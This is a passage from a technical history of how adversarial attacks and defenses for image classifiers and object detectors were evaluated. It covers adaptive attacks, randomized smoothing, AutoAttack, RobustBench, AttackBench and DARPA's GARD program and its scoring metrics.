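| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Followed gradients that the defense makes useless on purpose | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error Correcting Codes | Ran through a numerically unstable chain of functions | 57% | under 5% |
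| Mixup Inference | Averaged the results of failed attacks instead of averaging gradients | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Used a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success | 55% | 37% |

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected Asymmetrical Adversarial Training to withstand their attacks. Adding k-Winners-Take-All to adversarial training made the model less robust, as its accuracy under attack fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone would have left.

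The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques, but no single one would have worked on all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They offered an informal "no-free-lunch" principle that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. They also noted that AutoAttack, the standard suite by Croce and Hein, had been run on four of the same defenses and only partly succeeded on two of them, where hand-built attacks succeeded completely. This is good evidence against relying on a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't rule out a program that studies each defense and writes a new attack for it, which researchers began to try with AI agents in 2025.

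### Testing the attack itself

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. The 2019 checklist had suggested telling these apart by running any new attack on a model deliberately built to be vulnerable. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) developed this into a standard test.

The tester takes one picture and makes many randomly altered copies, some well inside the attacker's budget and others using all of it. The tester keeps every layer of the defended network except the last, and trains a new last layer to separate the two groups, with the original picture in the first. If the separation isn't perfect, the tester skips that picture. If it is, every copy in the second group is an adversarial example for the original picture, because it lies within the budget and gets a different label. The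 tester then runs the defender's own attack on the modified network, and the attack fails the test if it finds no adversarial example, since at least one exists.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% of pictures. They also run a purely random search with about as many tries as the attack. If the random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted examples are ones the detector accepts. An attack could pass this version while ignoring the detector, so in the second version the attack has to find planted examples that the detector rejects.

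Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, a set that only partly overlaps with Tramèr's. For eleven of these defenses, the original attacks failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven. Nobody had broken the other two, so they were a better trial of the method.

For one of the two defenses, the original attack found the planted example for only 4% of pictures. The code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, so the attack was altering the model it was meant to fool. With those statistics frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test on every picture and cut the real defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defense was a detector whose inventors had attacked only the classifier behind it. An attack on both parts scored 99% on the test and reduced accuracy from 99% to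 below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the experimenters had aimed it away from the model's prediction instead of away from the correct label. When the model was wrong, the attack sometimes changed its prediction to the correct label. The test can't detect this flaw because the modified network always labels the original picture correctly. In the other evaluation, random search succeeded on more than 75% of pictures, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

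A pass is therefore a minimum requirement. Defenders also have some freedom in setting the test's difficulty. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest version, relax it until the attack passes, and then compare the result with random search. Four of the stronger attacks that broke their defenses still fell short of the pass mark, which suggests that better attacks may exist.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, looked for signs of trouble in the attack's own progress instead. They defined six indicators that a program can compute, each with a suggested repair:

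| Sign of failure | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth replacement in the backward pass (BPDA) |
| The loss jumps when the picture barely changes | Average over random changes (EOT) |
| The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later, harmless picture | Return the best picture found |
| The loss is still falling when the attack stops | Take more or larger steps |
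| The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Attack the complete defense |
| An attack with no limit on the change fails | Choose a different loss |

For Ensemble Diversity, the fourth sign appeared on every picture, and raising the number of attack steps from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy from 48% to zero. Repairing the attacks on six other defenses, including defensive distillation, lowered the accuracy of each to 9% or less. No sign appeared for an adversarially trained model, which kept 48% accuracy. These trials used only 100 pictures per model, and Pintor and colleagues had mostly chosen defenses whose flaws they already knew. A person still has to design the last two repairs in the table.

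The third sign exposed a bug in widely used software. The PGD attacks in the four most popular libraries returned the last picture they reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. One of the four was CleverHans, which Goodfellow and Papernot had promoted as a source of reference attacks, so sharing an implementation can spread mistakes as well as prevent them.

Pintor and colleagues also checked six newer models thought to be robust. Against each one, an attack allowed to change the picture without limit failed on at least two of ten pictures. They called the published results unreliable but did not go on to break the models.

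### Why weak tests persisted

Pintor and colleagues wrote that researchers had mostly neglected the 2019 guidelines, and cited the thirteen defenses in Tramèr's study as evidence. At least one of those defenses dated from 2018, before the guidelines, so the study can't reliably show whether the guidelines helped. Still, Carlini had expected to find clear progress and was disappointed. The defenses had failed in the same way as earlier ones, by making gradient descent difficult, although their papers often included long arguments that they did not do this.

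Carlini gave three reasons why defenses were poorly tested. First, testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. Second, there were too few qualified reviewers. Each of the three main conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 papers on defenses, so a few were bound to reach reviewers who could not spot a weak test. Third, someone who has spent six months on a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini thought bad evaluations happened because good ones take time and nobody demanded that time, not because anyone set out to do a bad one.

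In Carlini's experience, reviewers also rewarded overly broad claims, rejecting good papers that promised protection only against a limited attacker and accepting ones that claimed high accuracy under every threat model. Carlini thought practically all of these broad claims were false and wanted conferences to accept more modest work. This is one researcher's impression, but Carlini had by then broken dozens of defenses and knew the literature well.

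Zimmermann and colleagues add that critics carried the burden of proof. To discredit a defense, they had to produce working adversarial examples, which could take weeks, whereas a mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to one faulty line. A failed attack test is meant to serve the same purpose as that faulty line. Independent checks were also scarce. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-examined existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

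### Certified defenses

Certified defenses avoid the problem of weak attacks because they rely on proofs. For years, such proofs worked only on networks too small for ImageNet, except in the case of randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for that method.

The method makes many copies of a picture and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. An ordinary classifier labels the copies, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Suppose that label has a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every picture within a Euclidean distance of

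$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The proof relies on overlap. If an attacker shifts the picture by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by the same amount, and the old and new clouds still largely coincide when $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most from the shift. With two classes, even that classifier still gives the top label a probability of

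$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a shift of 0.32 lowers the probability from 90% to no less than 74%. This lower bound reaches 50% at a shift of 0.64, where the guarantee ends. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, so it works for networks of any size, and it holds even against attacks not yet invented.

The noise lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a model that labeled 67% correctly without an attack. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a model that labeled 44% correctly without an attack. Both radii are small compared with the changes many attack tests allow. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 color picture by 8 out of 255, as those tests permit, amounts to a distance of about 12.

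Certification is also slow. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture. This took 110 seconds per picture and left up to a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Predicting without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the model abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can force the model to abstain by nudging a picture toward a near tie between classes.

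Later methods remove much of the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) used this approach to improve on the best certified accuracies for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Smoothing still takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per picture, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), which instead limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on chance, and it now works for networks with a billion parameters.

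Researchers disagree about how much security a certificate provides. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification as a way out of the cycle of attacks and defenses, and treats resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. Certification does end the cycle within the threat model that the proof assumes, but a certificate for small pixel changes usually doesn't cover other changes, such as rotating the picture.

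Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that a certificate shows only that a label is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would receive a certificate for every picture. In a test, researchers know the right labels and count only correct answers, so certified accuracy is a true lower bound. In use, nobody knows the right label, and an attacker may have altered the picture before the model receives it, in which case the certificate shows only that a wrong label is stable. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by revealing where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

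## 2020 to 2026: standard attack suites and public rankings

The 2019 guidelines left the hardest part of a test, designing and tuning the attack, to the people whose defense it might break. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They attributed this to the lack of a test that worked without retuning for each new defense, and in 2020 they released one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks on an image classifier with the same settings for every model, and the user supplies only the model, the images and the budget.

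### How AutoAttack works

Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout, and its success depends heavily on that choice. AutoAttack uses a version called Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it goes. It starts at twice the budget, or 16 for a budget of 8, so a single step can cross the whole permitted range. At fixed checkpoints, the program decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The program halves the step in either of two cases:

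- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the program did not halve the step there.

Suppose 15 of Auto-PGD's first 22 steps raised the loss. That is 68%, which is below the required share, so Auto-PGD cuts the step size from 16 to 8 and resumes from the best picture found so far. Large early steps explore the permitted range, and smaller later steps refine the best result. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of them.

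The usual loss, called cross-entropy, has the weakness that defensive distillation had exposed: its gradient can vanish when a network's scores are large. Carlini and Wagner had used differences between scores instead, but these still grow with the scores. Croce and Hein divided one difference by another, which cancels the scale. They called the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

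Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Scores of 1,000, 600 and 200 give the same value. The loss is positive only when a wrong class has the highest score.

AutoAttack combines these pieces with two older attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
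- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss. It runs nine times, aiming at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine target classes. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and uses no gradients. It may query the model 5,000 times per picture.

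A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, as the definition of robust accuracy requires. Using different attacks also protects the test when one of them fails. On the model where it did worst, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for targeted Auto-PGD.

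### Retesting published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent conference papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. In the worst case, a digit classifier's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used a much more compute-intensive attack with 180 restarts. Nine randomized models also scored below their published figures, seven by more than 10 points.

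The errors had also distorted comparisons between defenses. These four were among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested with a budget of 8:

| Defense | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled pictures | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |

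Adversarial interpolation training had the highest reported accuracy of the 25 defenses, but under AutoAttack it did worse than the much older method of Mądry and colleagues, so anyone choosing a defense by its published accuracy would have picked the wrong one. The best defense under AutoAttack was adversarial training with extra images, whose reported accuracy was only three percentage points too high.

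Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, not as the ultimate attack. They designed it to need about as much computation as defense papers already used on average.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking based on AutoAttack. An earlier website, RobustML, collected claims about defenses and outside attempts to refute them, but it ran no attack of its own and received too few attempts. Earlier competitions recorded only the best defenses as of their deadlines. RobustBench stays open to new entries, and its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model.

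The main rankings assume a white-box attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, or by up to 4 out of 255 on ImageNet. Another ranking limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images to 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. RobustBench also ranks models by their average accuracy on images with naturally occurring kinds of damage, without an attacker.

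Entries must satisfy three rules, which keep out defenses that AutoAttack can't evaluate reliably. First, the model must have usable gradients. This excludes defenses that round pixel values, because each needs a suitable replacement gradient, and finding one is difficult to standardize. Second, the model must not use randomness, because averaging over random draws does not always produce a strong attack, and a model whose answer changes between runs needs a different definition of robust accuracy. Third, the model must not run an optimization for each picture before labeling it, because computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or takes a lot of computation.

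Croce and colleagues acknowledged that these rules could bias the ranking. They preferred reliable scores to a complete list and promised to relax the rules if better standard tests appeared. The rules also exclude randomized smoothing, although the RobustBench project page says that methods with proofs can offer real protection.

Anyone can submit a stronger result from an adaptive attack to the ranking, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. AutoAttack also issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks, a familiar sign of a faulty test. The threshold came from experience with k-Winners-Take-All, the defense that Tramèr and colleagues had broken. AutoAttack left one such model with 18.50% accuracy, compared with the reported 52.4%, but 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%.

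In April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 CIFAR-10 models. The leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was a large network trained adversarially with 300 million additional synthetic pictures. It labeled 93.68% of clean pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack. The best model in 2021 had scored 66.56% under attack, and the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, at 44.04%. Accuracy under attack has therefore improved, but even the leader mislabels about a quarter of these tiny pictures when they are attacked. Every model in the top ten dates from 2023 or 2024, so either progress has slowed or fewer people are submitting.

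CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10, and the leading model in its RobustBench ranking had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind but criticizes it for lacking undefended models for comparison. The CIFAR-10 list includes one, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, but a single network isn't enough to measure how much each defense reduces clean accuracy on each network design. *VanillaBench* finds that recent defenses reduce clean accuracy less than early ones did, though the loss is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

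### What a fixed suite can miss

The retest makes a strong case for a standard suite. It corrected errors of 30 points or more that peer reviewers had missed, without adapting anything to the individual defenses, and it put the models on the same scale. RobustBench added a collection of more than 80 downloadable models, which also helps people who design attacks, since they had usually tested new attacks on the same two well-known defenses. On one of these, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best attack led the second best by only 0.03 points, so testing on it could hardly show which attack was better in general.

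But once everyone knows the test, a defense can do well by stopping just those four attacks. Croce and colleagues expected this, so they invited adaptive attacks. The April 2026 rankings contain four telling cases in which researchers added a component to an already robust model. One component, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Another, a neural ODE block, is meant to make the network's output more stable.

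| Added component | Data | Original model | With component, under AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every addition seemed to help under AutoAttack but left the model slightly worse than before under a better-suited attack. For MeanSparse, that attack was Auto-PGD with a smooth replacement for the new component in the backward pass. For the neural ODE, adding adversarial examples computed on the original model was enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the original models were not tested with an attack designed for them. It also does not show that anyone tuned a defense to AutoAttack, because a component that happens to obstruct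 gradients would have the same effect. Either way, an improvement of one or two points under AutoAttack is weak evidence that a new component works.

The suite also covers only a narrow range of changes. Croce and colleagues warned that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, and listed adversarial patches among the threats they hoped to add. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness? (2021)* argues that the standard budget of 8 is unrealistically large. In its tests, simple detectors caught nearly all the resulting pictures, and AutoAttack became less effective as image resolution increased. The resolution result is a fair warning against generalizing from CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. The objection about detection is weaker because AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, and attackers who did try had beaten most of the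 detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied in 2017.

AutoAttack, the standard test, is too strong to show differences between models with no defense. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compared image classifiers on many qualities besides accuracy, found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all undefended models below 10% accuracy. It therefore relied mainly on FGSM and PGD, weaker attacks that spread the scores out. Running AutoAttack with a smaller perturbation budget would probably have spread them out too, without the risk that a weaker attack overestimates the robustness of models whose gradients are hard to follow.

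### Testing the attacks themselves

The value of a standard suite depends on its attacks, but researchers had compared attacks about as carelessly as defenses. The comparisons in which each new attack seemed to beat its predecessors used different models, software and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks under the same conditions. Its code counts every forward and backward pass through the model and stops the attack after 2,000. It also keeps the best adversarial example the attack finds, which avoids the bug that Pintor and colleagues had discovered in popular libraries.

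Some attacks look for any error within a fixed budget, while others look for the smallest change that causes one. To compare them, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the budget. The curve starts at the model's clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows, and a better attack makes it fall sooner. They also draw a curve for an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found for each picture. An attack's "optimality" on a model is

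$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. $A$ is the area under the attack's curve up to that budget, and $A^{*}$ is the area under the best attack's curve. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 10, so $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 9. If the best attack leaves an area of 3 and another leaves 4.5, the second attack's optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. An attack's ranking score is its average optimality over all the models.

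The results supported the design of AutoAttack. Its targeted version of Auto-PGD ranked first under the usual per-pixel limit, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100%, so combining several still helps.

More worryingly, the same attack could perform very differently depending on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a popular library, scored about 26%. ART restarts the attack from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its 2,000 passes before trying smaller changes. It might have done much better with more computation, and the gap was smaller under the usual per-pixel limit, at 97.5% against 77.5%.

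The original code isn't always the safer choice, either. On ImageNet, under the per-pixel limit, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1%, while another library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss by default and the library used the DLR loss. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with both losses, so the difference matters less there, but anyone who ran only the original code's default would have tested with a much weaker attack. The comparison also found coding errors, including one attack that crashed unless every picture was already misclassified at its starting point.

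The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out that a company could certify a weak model in good faith after testing it with a poorly implemented attack. They advise users to check an attack's code before relying on it.

AttackBench's optimality score compares each attack only with the best of those tested, and nobody knows how far that is from the best possible. If a defense blocks all the tested attacks, a poor attack can still get a high score. AttackBench also runs attacks as published, with default settings, so it can identify a good starting point but can't replace an attack designed for a particular defense.

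### Attacks on object detectors

Image classifiers are easy to test in a standard way because an attack either changes the label or it doesn't. An object detector, which a self-driving car might use, has to find every object in a scene, draw a box around it and name it. An attacker can make it miss an object, report one that isn't there, or get the name or the box wrong. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found that papers on such attacks used different data and measures of success, so their results were almost impossible to compare.

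Attacks even defined the budget, $\epsilon$, differently. In one attack, it limited the total change to a pixel, while in another it limited only the change at each step. The per-pixel limit was also a poor guide to what people would notice. The OSFD attack made the smallest maximum change of any tested, at 7, but scored 0.19 on LPIPS, which measures visible difference using the internal features of neural networks. Another attack, with a limit of 10, had a lower LPIPS score of 0.11.

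Winter and colleagues ran four recent attacks on seven detectors, using the same pictures and measures. They left out patches and physical objects because printing, lighting and camera angle are hard to standardize. Most of the tests measured how well an attack computed on one detector transferred to another, and OSFD transferred best. The table shows how much OSFD reduced a standard detection score, as a percentage of the score without an attack. Each column heading names the detector on which the attacker computed the change to the picture.

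| Detector under attack | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| DETR | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% |
| YOLOX | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DINO | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

DINO is a modern detector built on transformers, networks that learn which parts of an input to relate to each other. The other three attacks lowered its score by less than 5%. Winter and colleagues concluded that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors, but their figures support a narrower claim. OSFD did severe damage to DETR, which also uses a transformer, and to the Mask R-CNN in this test, which used one as its backbone, the part that extracts features from the picture. OSFD lowered DINO's score most when the attacker had computed the change on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is of the same family as DINO's, so similarity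 between the two networks may matter more than whether the target uses a transformer. Nobody attacked DINO directly, so the result is little evidence of how it would fare against a white-box attacker.

Winter and colleagues also retrained YOLOv3 on attacked pictures. When all of these pictures came from the OSFD attack, the retrained detector had a detection score of 53.5 against the strongest version of EBAD, an attack that makes detectors mislabel objects. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD pictures with EBAD ones raised the score to 64.8. The improvement may not hold against an attacker who responds to the retraining, because the test pictures were probably made to fool the original detector. The detector trained only on OSFD scored 73.5 on clean pictures and 73.9 on pictures altered by a third attack, CAA, but an attack computed against that detector should have lowered its score.

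## 2019: a US program to test defenses by threat scenario

Standard attack suites made defenses easier to compare, but mostly against small digital changes to images. Attacks using stickers on a road sign, a poisoned training set or a doctored voice recording need other tests. In February 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program to cover such attacks. GARD would fund new defenses and a testbed, meaning shared software and data for running the same evaluation on any defense. Each evaluation would follow a scenario, a fixed combination of task, data, threat model, attacks and measures.

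### DARPA's diagnosis

DARPA wrote in its launch statement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that existing defenses protected against attacks chosen in advance and remained vulnerable to others. Six days later, it published *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the solicitation inviting researchers to apply for funding. There, the agency also criticized tests for often using "simplistic measures that are less relevant to security" and refused to fund projects that only defended against specific attacks. It viewed adversarial training more favorably, but noted that the method was slow and offered narrow protection.

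DARPA's list of what the scenarios should vary suggests what it thought researchers had neglected, although it did not say which measures it considered simplistic. Most researchers had studied still images, often from very simple datasets, and had attacked only classifiers. GARD would add sound and video, use collections at least as large as ImageNet, and include systems that locate objects or make predictions. Many published attacks assumed unlimited computing power, so GARD would count time and resources. It would also include "blind" attackers, who cannot query the model and have to rely on adversarial examples that transfer from another model.

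DARPA emphasized physical attacks because they get around any defense that protects only data already inside the system. For example, a car's camera could add a cryptographic signature to every picture, and the car's computer could reject pictures whose signature doesn't match. This defense would stop every attacker who alters pixels after the camera has signed the picture, so it would get a perfect score on a test that used only digital changes. But putting a sticker on a stop sign would still work, because the camera would photograph the sticker and sign the picture.

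DARPA excluded some problems from the program, including data theft, ordinary cybersecurity, attacks on military systems and robustness to random noise. It excluded noise because an attacker can reliably produce an input that would almost never occur by chance.

### Separate teams and a government evaluator

DARPA planned GARD for 48 months, starting in December 2019. Several teams would work on theory and defenses, and one would build the testbed. DARPA let organizations apply for both kinds of work but would not choose the same one for both, to prevent conflicts of interest and keep the results objective. Bruce Draper, who later managed GARD, told Federal News Network that 13 organizations were working on it. Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology.

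A separate Government Evaluator would write the scenarios and run the evaluations on the testbed, using attacks supplied by the testbed team. Carlini had pointed out that defenders have little incentive to break their own work, and under GARD someone else would run the deciding test. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us about the Development of More Resilient AI for Cybersecurity* (2021) recommends that governments act as an "honest broker" in testing security products and points to GARD as a model.

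Independent testers can still run weak attacks. DARPA also promised the defense teams ample notice of the scenarios. The government would choose the attacks at the outset and update the list before evaluations. Teams need some notice to get their software working, but it also lets them tune a defense to the attacks they expect.

The scenarios would become harder in three phases, with a main evaluation near the end of each and less formal ones in between.

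| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Sensors | One | Several, such as two cameras | Several kinds, such as video with sound |
| Attacks added | Altered inputs or poisoned training data | Black-box attacks, backdoors and combined attacks | White-box attacks |

In the third phase, defenses could also respond during an attack, for example by collecting more data.

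White-box attacks come last in the schedule, which is odd because Carlini and colleagues had advised defenders to assume them from the start. Elsewhere in the solicitation, DARPA promised scenarios with white-box, black-box and blind attackers without tying them to a phase, so the schedule may only describe a shift in emphasis.

At least one evaluation in each phase had to be in the physical world, while the others could be digital or simulated. That minimum is low for attacks that depend so much on viewing conditions, but AutoAttack and the RobustBench rankings include no physical tests.

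### Two measures of a defense

A defense might keep 60% accuracy in an easy scenario and 40% in a hard one, so accuracy alone is a poor way to compare results across scenarios. DARPA instead combined four accuracies:

- $N$ is the accuracy of the undefended model without an attack.
- $P$ is the accuracy of the undefended model under attack.
- $M$ is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.
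- $B$ is the accuracy under attack with a baseline defense, for which DARPA suggested the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares that recovery with the baseline's:

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

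Suppose an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%. The new defense brings it back up to 50%, and the baseline brings it up to 30%. Then

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{0.50-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.5, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{0.50-0.10}{0.30-0.10} = 2.$$

The new defense recovers half of what the attack destroyed, twice as much as the baseline.

If the attack is so weak that the undefended model still scores 80%, and the defense raises this to 85%, DFOM is 0.05/0.10, which is again 0.5. But the defense has corrected the model's answers on only 5 pictures in 100 instead of 40, and the test doesn't show how well it would work against a strong attack.

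DARPA also listed an auxiliary measure, $N-M$, the accuracy still missing with the defense in place, and warned that it "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense." In the two examples, $N-M$ is 0.40 in the first and 0.05 in the second, where the weak attack makes the defense look nearly perfect. DFOM is better in one respect, because a defense that does nothing has $M = P$ and scores zero, however weak the attack. But a defense that does a little against a weak attack can still score well on DFOM, and DARPA gave no such warning about it.

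An attack can also work well on the undefended model but fail on the defended one only because the defense hides the gradients the attack needs. Suppose this happens to the strong attack, with $P$ at 0.10 and $M$ at 0.87. DFOM is then 0.96. If an adaptive attack later lowers $M$ to 0.12, DFOM falls to 0.025. Defensive distillation would probably have produced a result like this in 2015.

DIBD has a further weakness, because it grows without limit as the baseline's accuracy approaches that of the undefended model. In this table the new defense stays the same, with $M$ at 0.50 and $P$ at 0.10, and only the baseline changes:

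| Baseline accuracy under attack ($B$) | DIBD |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.14 | 10 |
| 0.104 | 100 |

If $B$ equals $P$, DIBD is undefined. It can also be negative, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and may therefore do worse than no defense when the attack is weak. With $P$ at 0.88, $B$ at 0.86 and $M$ at 0.90, the new defense beats both alternatives but has a DIBD of −1.

DARPA expected DIBD to be the more useful measure across scenarios, because the baseline would face the same difficulties as the new defense. This reasoning holds only if the baseline suits all the scenarios about equally well. For example, adversarial training against small pixel changes may do little against a patch. Almost any defense built for patches would then get a high DIBD.

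Neither ratio includes the defended model's accuracy on clean inputs. Two defenses with $M$ at 0.50 get the same scores even if one labels 88% of clean pictures correctly and the other only 50%. The omission matters less as scores rise, because an attacker can always change nothing, so a model's accuracy under attack can't exceed its clean accuracy. With $N$ at 0.90 and $P$ at 0.10, a DFOM of 0.95 requires 86% accuracy under attack and therefore at least 86% on clean pictures, but a DFOM of 0.3 requires only 34%. Armory, the testbed that GARD produced, reports accuracy on clean test data separately in its poisoning tests, according to the *Poisoning* page of its documentation.

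To judge defenses, DARPA planned to record the two ratios along with false alarms, the computation and energy a defense needed, and what an attack required, such as the number of queries or poisoned samples. A defense could meet its target and still take too much computation to be practical.

### The targets

Each phase had its own targets, and a defense had to exceed them:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
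|---|---|---|---|
| DFOM, all data | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| DIBD, images | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| DIBD, sound and video | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

These targets were very ambitious, and some may have been impossible to reach. DIBD equals the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's, and DFOM is 1 for a defense that recovers all the lost accuracy. Even such a defense can exceed a DIBD of 3 only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and a DIBD of 100 only if the baseline recovers less than 1%. DARPA didn't explain the higher targets for sound and video. It noted that little research existed on attacks against audio systems, so it may have expected the baseline to be almost useless there.

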